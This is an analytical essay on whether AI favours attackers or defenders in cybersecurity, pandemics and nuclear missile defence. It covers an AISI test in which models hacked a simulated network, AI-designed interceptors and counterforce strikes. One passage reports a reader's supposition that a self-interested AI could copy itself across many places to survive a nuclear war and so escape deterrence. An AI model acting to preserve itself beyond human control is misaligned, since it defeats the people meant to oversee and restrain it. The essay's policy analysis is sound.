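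Other maintainers have received less reliable reports. VulnCheck says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner because the reports didn't describe real vulnerabilities. False reports use up a maintainer's time roughly as decoys use up a missile defender's interceptors, although nobody is sending the reports to deceive. AI could help by checking reports before a person reads them.

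There are also signs that different people are now finding the same flaws, which would favour defenders. VulnCheck counted two duplicates among Anthropic's findings in September and more than 1,600 in November, and thinks the number rose because other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Duplicates are still only about 4 per cent of the findings. The rise may partly reflect better record-keeping, and it doesn't show how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders.

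Mozilla's argument that defects are finite is weakest for software that is still changing. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that its bugs might then grow more complex at least as fast as the ability to find them improves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who similarly expects AI to produce more products to defend, and more complex ones. He also thinks AI may help people design software with fewer vulnerabilities.

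### What the attackers can do

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

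According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The result is strong evidence that attackers' tools have improved very quickly. It is much weaker evidence about the balance between offence and defence, because the attacker had a new model and the defender had neither AI nor people responding to the attack. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, A rose sharply while D stayed fixed. A fairer test would let the defender use equally capable models to look for weaknesses in the network beforehand and respond during the attack.

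Real attacks have increased too. In early November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

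This is partly good news for defenders, who already know how to close those gaps. It also means that finding the last few flaws in Firefox will do little to protect an organisation that hasn't installed last year's patches. Such organisations could stay on the difficult part of the curve for a long time, even if the best-defended companies get past it.

### Why defenders may be slower

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI will help attackers more because defenders can't yet use it as freely (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if its AI crashes a victim's computer, but a hospital could lose a great deal if it lets AI change its systems automatically.

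*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) builds a related problem into a mathematical model. Attackers study the defences they face and direct their AI against them, so each dollar of defensive AI loses some of its value. Defenders also have to test every change to make sure it doesn't break anything. This is a serious objection to assuming that equal investment produces equal growth, as people often do when they apply Garfinkel and Dafoe's result.

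*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of speed by treating the search for a flaw as a race. If the attacker wins, it can use the flaw until the defender repairs the damage. Suppose an attacker would take 100 days on average to find a flaw and the defender 50. If the times vary randomly in the way the paper assumes, the attacker wins a third of the time, and this doesn't change if AI makes both ten times faster. But if repairs also take three days instead of 30, each success is worth only a tenth as much, and the attacker may decide that attacking isn't worth the effort.

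Many victims of cyberattacks can recover, whereas nobody can repair a city a few days after a nuclear explosion. But an attack on a power grid could still kill people before engineers restore the supply. On the 2026 evidence, attackers probably have the advantage over many organisations for now, but software lacks the features that would make that advantage permanent.

### Outbreaks, vaccines and cleaner air

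Garfinkel and Dafoe mention attacks with pathogens only as a subject for future work. Defending against pathogens resembles missile defence more closely than defending software does, because an infection multiplies without further effort by the attacker. If 100 people are infected and cases double every five days, there could be about 100 million cases after 100 days. If health authorities lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, there would be 3,200 cases.

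Vaccines are slow by comparison. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. Researchers had designed some of these vaccines within days of getting the sequence, and most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing. AI might therefore speed up the design of both pathogens and vaccines, but the defender would still face most of the delay. Governments could shorten it by building factories and preparing trials before an outbreak.

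Unlike a warhead, an outbreak gives defenders time to respond after the first failure. Health authorities stopped the SARS outbreak of 2003 after about 8,000 known cases, without a vaccine, mainly by finding and isolating patients. Detecting an outbreak one doubling time earlier halves the number of cases they must handle. However, isolation works much less well against a disease that spreads before people feel ill, as COVID-19 did.

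Whether there is a fixed set of gaps depends on the kind of defence. Making a new vaccine for each new pathogen is like firing an interceptor at each new warhead, because the list of possible pathogens has no clear end. But pathogens reach people by only a few routes, such as air, water, food and touch. Clean indoor air and good masks can block many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet.

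This kind of protection works more like filling a border with troops. The first few buildings with clean air do little to stop an epidemic, because people still catch the disease elsewhere. If enough buildings have it, each patient infects fewer than one other person on average and the outbreak shrinks. Defenders therefore don't have to stop every infection, whereas they would have to stop every warhead. This makes spending on broad defences more likely to favour defenders than a race between new pathogens and new vaccines would be.

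## Whether AI could make missile defence work

Attackers have kept their advantage over missile defences mainly because interceptors are expensive, decoys are cheap and a major power has too many warheads to stop. Some writers expect advanced AI to change this, and perhaps to end nuclear deterrence as a result. The most detailed case is *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* by Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Pimpale imagines that in the mid-2030s either the United States or China is well ahead in AI and uses it for most of the design work on new weapons.

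Even then, he thinks a defence against an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal would probably fail. In his scenario, the leading country first destroys most of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack (a counterforce strike). Its interceptors then have to stop only the missiles that survive.

### Fewer warheads to stop

The table shows how much a first strike could help the defence. It starts from Russia's 1,596 deployed missile warheads and ignores decoys.

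| Share that survives the first strike | Warheads fired in reply | Get through if the defence stops 90% | Get through if it stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,596 | 160 | 16 |
| 20% | 319 | 32 | 3 |
| 5% | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 16 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The surviving warheads would probably come in groups, because missing a single Russian submarine could leave 64 of them. If a defence had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, it would have only a 53 per cent chance of stopping them all. That would rise to 85 per cent if the defence could hit the submarine's 16 missiles before they released their warheads, with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each missile.

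### What AI might do to prices

Pimpale expects AI to help cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. The leading country could then buy hundreds, each with many small kill vehicles, and he thinks they could very likely stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each.

The next table applies his price to the earlier cost comparison, in which the attacker pays $90 million for each missile and the defender fires four interceptors at each object. A ratio below one means defence is cheaper. The last column adds the cost of a $21 million silo for each interceptor. Pimpale doubts that AI would make silos much cheaper, because building them is mostly manual work.

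| What the attacker adds | Ratio at $90 million per interceptor | Ratio at $3 million | Ratio at $24 million, with a silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile with one warhead | 4 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| A missile with six warheads | 24 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| A missile with one warhead and ten convincing decoys | 44 | 1.5 | 12 |

The price cut would help a great deal, but the defender would also have to store interceptors more cheaply and deal with decoys. Putting several kill vehicles on each rocket would partly achieve both.

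It is doubtful whether AI could cut prices that far. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on sales and administration. If AI did all of this work for nothing, the companies would still spend a third to a half of what they spend now. Cutting the price from $70 million to $3 million is a more than twentyfold reduction, so most of it would have to come from cheaper production. The cost-exchange ratio excludes development costs anyway.

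Pimpale has some evidence that production could become cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over very few units. But he also says that mass production depends on practical knowledge that engineers and factory workers have never written down, which AI may not be able to supply. And the ratio improves only if the attacker's costs don't fall too. He assumes that Russia would have to rely on freely available AI models several years behind the best.

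His figures for interceptors in orbit are even more optimistic. He would put up 100,000 of them for about $20 billion, half to build them and half to launch them. The number of interceptors is plausible. In 1991 a Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in less than four minutes, about the time it takes for fresh interceptors to come into range. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping one fast-burning missile requires 1,600 to 3,600 interceptors in orbit, so stopping all 16 would take roughly 26,000 to 58,000.

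Pimpale's price is much harder to believe. He starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an SDI plan for small orbiting interceptors that the United States never built. That estimate is around $1 million per interceptor in today's money, and he guesses that AI and mass production would cut it to about a tenth. At the Congressional Budget Office's average of $22 million each, 100,000 interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion. At ten times Pimpale's total of $20 billion, the system would cost $200 billion, plus $40 billion a year to replace satellites that last five years. A superpower could afford that, though the annual cost would be more than twice what the Pentagon now plans to spend each year on Golden Dome.

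Pimpale proposes using a laser to tell decoys from warheads. A short pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, and the escaping vapour would push the object. A balloon would move noticeably, but a heavy warhead would hardly move. This needs much less power than destroying a warhead, and AI could speed up the design of the lasers. The attacker could respond with heavier decoys, but would then have to carry fewer warheads. If the method worked, it would help the defender more than another cut in the price of interceptors, but nobody has shown that it works against real decoys in space.

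### Fifty drones against ten warheads

In *Will nuclear ICBMs in their current form be obsolete soon?*, Thomas Kwa, who says he is no expert on the subject, imagines intercepting warheads far more cheaply with the small drones that Ukraine and Russia use against each other's drones. These fly at up to 300 km/h, reach an altitude of 5 km and cost $1,000 to $10,000 each. A warhead falls so fast that hitting an object of about 100 grams would destroy it, so a drone only has to get in its way. Satellites would provide 15 minutes' warning and predict the warhead's position to within 100 metres.

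In Kwa's example, a missile carries ten warheads and the defender sends five drones at each. The 50 drones cost $1.5 million, at $30,000 each. The missile costs about $30 million, roughly the price of an American Trident II, so the defender spends a twentieth as much as the attacker. Kwa assumes that the defender can pick out the warheads two minutes before impact, when air resistance begins to slow the decoys. A drone flying at 300 km/h covers 10 km in that time, which he thinks is about how far apart the warheads and decoys would be.

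The two minutes don't fit his other figures. He says that a warhead falls at about 3 km per second, so two minutes before impact it would still be roughly 300 km up, far above the air that separates it from the decoys. If the air separates them only in the last ten seconds, as the American Physical Society says, a drone can fly just 830 metres in that time. The National Research Council's figures allow about 28 seconds, enough to fly 2.3 km. The drone would also have to be in the air already, because climbing to 5 km at top speed takes a minute.

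A shorter range means the defender needs many more drones. The table gives the number needed to keep five drones within reach of every point in the continental United States, ignoring overlaps.

| Time to reach the warhead | Distance flown | Drones needed | Cost at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 km | 130,000 | $4 billion |
| 28 seconds | 2.3 km | 2.3 million | $70 billion |
| 10 seconds | 0.8 km | 18 million | $550 billion |

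The first row is close to Kwa's own suggestion of 100,000 drones to defend every city and silo. But five drones are enough for only one warhead, and an attacker could aim all ten warheads at the same city. To be ready for that, the defender would need 50 drones at each of the 132 population centres in the earlier example, or 6,600 in all. They would cost $198 million, more than six times as much as the missile. Even with two minutes, the defender loses its cost advantage once it has more than 20 separate places to protect.

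One reader of Kwa's post also objected that a missile's warheads are normally about 100 km apart, and sometimes 300 km, so drones waiting for one warhead couldn't help with the next. In the same exchange, readers also pointed out that if a defence stopped 99 per cent of about 4,000 Russian warheads, 40 would get through. Even at 99.999 per cent, there would be a 4 per cent chance that at least one did. Kwa replied that he didn't expect his system to reach 99 per cent without something like superintelligence. He claimed only that attack and defence might come to cost about the same, as they do in conventional war.

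Others doubted that the drones could hit a warhead. Turbulence might shift a falling warhead by about 10 metres, more than a slow drone could correct for at the last moment. Kwa suggested that the drone could fire a metal slug across the warhead's path, timed to a ten-thousandth of a second. He later found that small fixed fins could make a warhead swerve by tens or hundreds of metres, which is a more serious problem. An attacker could also explode one warhead above the drones to blind them before the others arrived.

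For Kwa's calculation to hold, sensors would have to identify the warheads minutes earlier, while they were still in space. The warheads would have to fall along predictable paths, and enough drones would have to be waiting in the right places. The defender would also have to be able to tolerate some warheads getting through, which is much more realistic for missile silos than for cities. But if sensors could reliably pick out warheads in space, existing interceptors would also become far more useful, and the defender might not need the drones.

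### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A counterforce strike depends on finding a rival's hidden weapons. Pimpale thinks mobile launchers would be the easier target. They are the size of large trucks, and Russia and China keep most of them in known garrisons in peacetime. They would disperse in a crisis, but radar satellites could follow vehicles on open roads. The United States plans to launch the first of a new set of these satellites in 2028.

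The owner could then cover remote roads with tunnels of metal mesh and cloth, which Pimpale says would take only weeks or months. If satellites began to detect exhaust leaking from the tunnels, the owner could switch to electric launchers. Each step would cost money, but the launchers might well survive.

Submarines are harder to find. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the faint wake a submerged submarine leaves on the surface, and certain lasers can reach about 200 metres down in clear weather. These methods give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine, and AI could help the drones operate without human control.

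In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why they doubt that this would work. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. Tracking them would take enormous numbers of drones and sensors, some in waters where the other side could destroy them. Countries could also broadcast recordings of submarine noise and hide launchers under netting among dummy trucks. These tricks are much simpler than the systems they are meant to defeat, so a country behind in AI could still use them.

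AI might even make hiding easier. RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks it could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. A country might change how its missiles and decoys behave in tests so that an enemy's missile defence AI learns the wrong patterns.

The sceptics' case is strongest if both sides have time to adapt, but adaptation is sometimes slow. Winter-Levy points out that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. Even then, he says, the advantage was never enough for a first strike that would have destroyed every Soviet weapon. Pimpale writes that many Americans in the 1980s believed they were getting close to being able to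 launch such a strike, and describes a secret government study from 1983 which found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

### Would a leader risk it?

Suppose a rival has four submarines at sea, and AI gives the attacker a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one before it can fire. The attacker would still miss at least one about 19 per cent of the time. If a surviving submarine carried 64 warheads and the attacker's missile defence had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each, at least one warhead would get through nearly half the time. The attacker would therefore run about a 9 per cent risk of losing a city, before counting any surviving mobile launchers or silos.

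These odds assume performance far better than anything available today, and nobody could check them beforehand. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. A country can test one interceptor or track one submarine, but it can't rehearse sinking all of a rival's submarines at once. A cyberattack on the rival's command system is also hard to test, because a trial run might look like the start of a war.

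Disabling that system might not be enough either. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to order retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect a first strike would have to be for a leader to risk it. Many academics think no leader would risk losing even a few cities. Winter-Levy says American policy has long placed more value on limiting the damage, and supporters of that approach see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A leader convinced that nuclear war was coming might accept odds that would be unthinkable in peacetime.

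A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay about how AI might overcome nuclear deterrence, pointed to a different exception, an AI system acting for itself. Such a system could keep copies in many places and restore them after a war, so the threat of losing 99 per cent of its own side might not deter it the way it deters presidents.

### If AI advances very quickly

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for a very fast "takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. They say that if one country can turn its progress into military power faster than its rivals can protect their weapons, there may be periods when the rivals are vulnerable. But they expect testing, bureaucracy and leaders' doubts to slow that country down even then.

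Pimpale may have underestimated how quickly AI itself would improve. He expects models to complete multi-day tasks on their own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 they could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Factories and rocket launches are harder to speed up. He allows three to five years for building the missile defence, and rivals would be able to see it being built.

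Software that finds submarines or launchers in data a country already collects could improve much faster than the country could build interceptors, and Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not know about the improvement. A sudden advance in AI might therefore make a first strike look easier years before the country had enough interceptors to stop the retaliation.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, even with a large lead in AI. China has its own AI industry, so it could keep improving its weapons and hiding places. The essay suggests that Russia is more vulnerable in the long run because it has little AI of its own, and that small nuclear powers are the most vulnerable, since their nuclear weapons would mainly give them more time.

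But a country that expected interceptors to stop its missiles could deliver a nuclear weapon in other ways, such as smuggling it across a border or sending it into a port by underwater drone. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the country could threaten to explode a stockpile on its own territory, which might damage the whole world's climate. Interceptors couldn't prevent that explosion, though the threat might not be believable because the country would probably destroy itself too.

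### Why success could be dangerous

Suppose a country has 600 missile warheads, and its rival could destroy 95 per cent of them in a first strike and intercept 90 per cent of any that are launched. About three of the country's warheads would reach their targets if it waited to be attacked, compared with about 60 if it fired first. This is offence-dominance in Jervis's timing sense. Firing first would still bring terrible retaliation, but a government that thought an attack was about to begin might do it anyway. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that even non-nuclear weapons could tempt a country to strike first if they threatened its ability to retaliate.

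The same country could try to restore its deterrent by building more weapons, but to land 20 warheads after absorbing the first strike, it would need about 4,000, nearly seven times as many as it started with. Smaller nuclear powers have responded to missile defences before. *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship* reports that France introduced improved warheads and Britain planned to raise the limit on its stockpile, partly so that their missiles could still get past Moscow's interceptors if Russia upgraded them.

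A build-up takes years, so a country might try quicker, riskier measures first. It could keep its missiles ready to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack, which would leave little time to recognise a false alarm. Goldstein and Salib think it might also give more officers the authority to launch, or build an automatic system like Dead Hand. Either would make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental launch more likely. Horowitz (2026) similarly expects countries that doubt their second strike to be more willing to use AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed.

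These dangers could arise even if the defence never worked, because a rival has to plan years ahead in case it does. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks China might act before the American lead in AI becomes decisive, most likely by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips are made. The United States did not use its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, but China can't be sure of the same restraint now.

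Naval Gazing's *In Defense of Missile Defense* argues that there is less to worry about. It estimates that even if American defences stopped 99 per cent of missiles, about three Chinese warheads or 10 to 15 Russian ones would still land, and that hardly any leader would accept such losses without a desperate need. This is a good reason to think that a president wouldn't start a war. The estimates are less reassuring about a crisis, because they assume that China and Russia can fire their whole arsenals. If either country feared losing most of its missiles on the ground, it would have good reason to fire early.

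Pimpale thinks a treaty could reduce the danger by limiting interceptors, missile-tracking satellites or the computing power used for weapons research. However, the leading country would have little reason to accept limits while its advantage was growing. He suggests the leading country could make its promises more believable by placing some of its military technology in escrow, which the weaker country would receive if the leader broke the agreement. Both governments would have to agree to this before either was confident it could win without a treaty.
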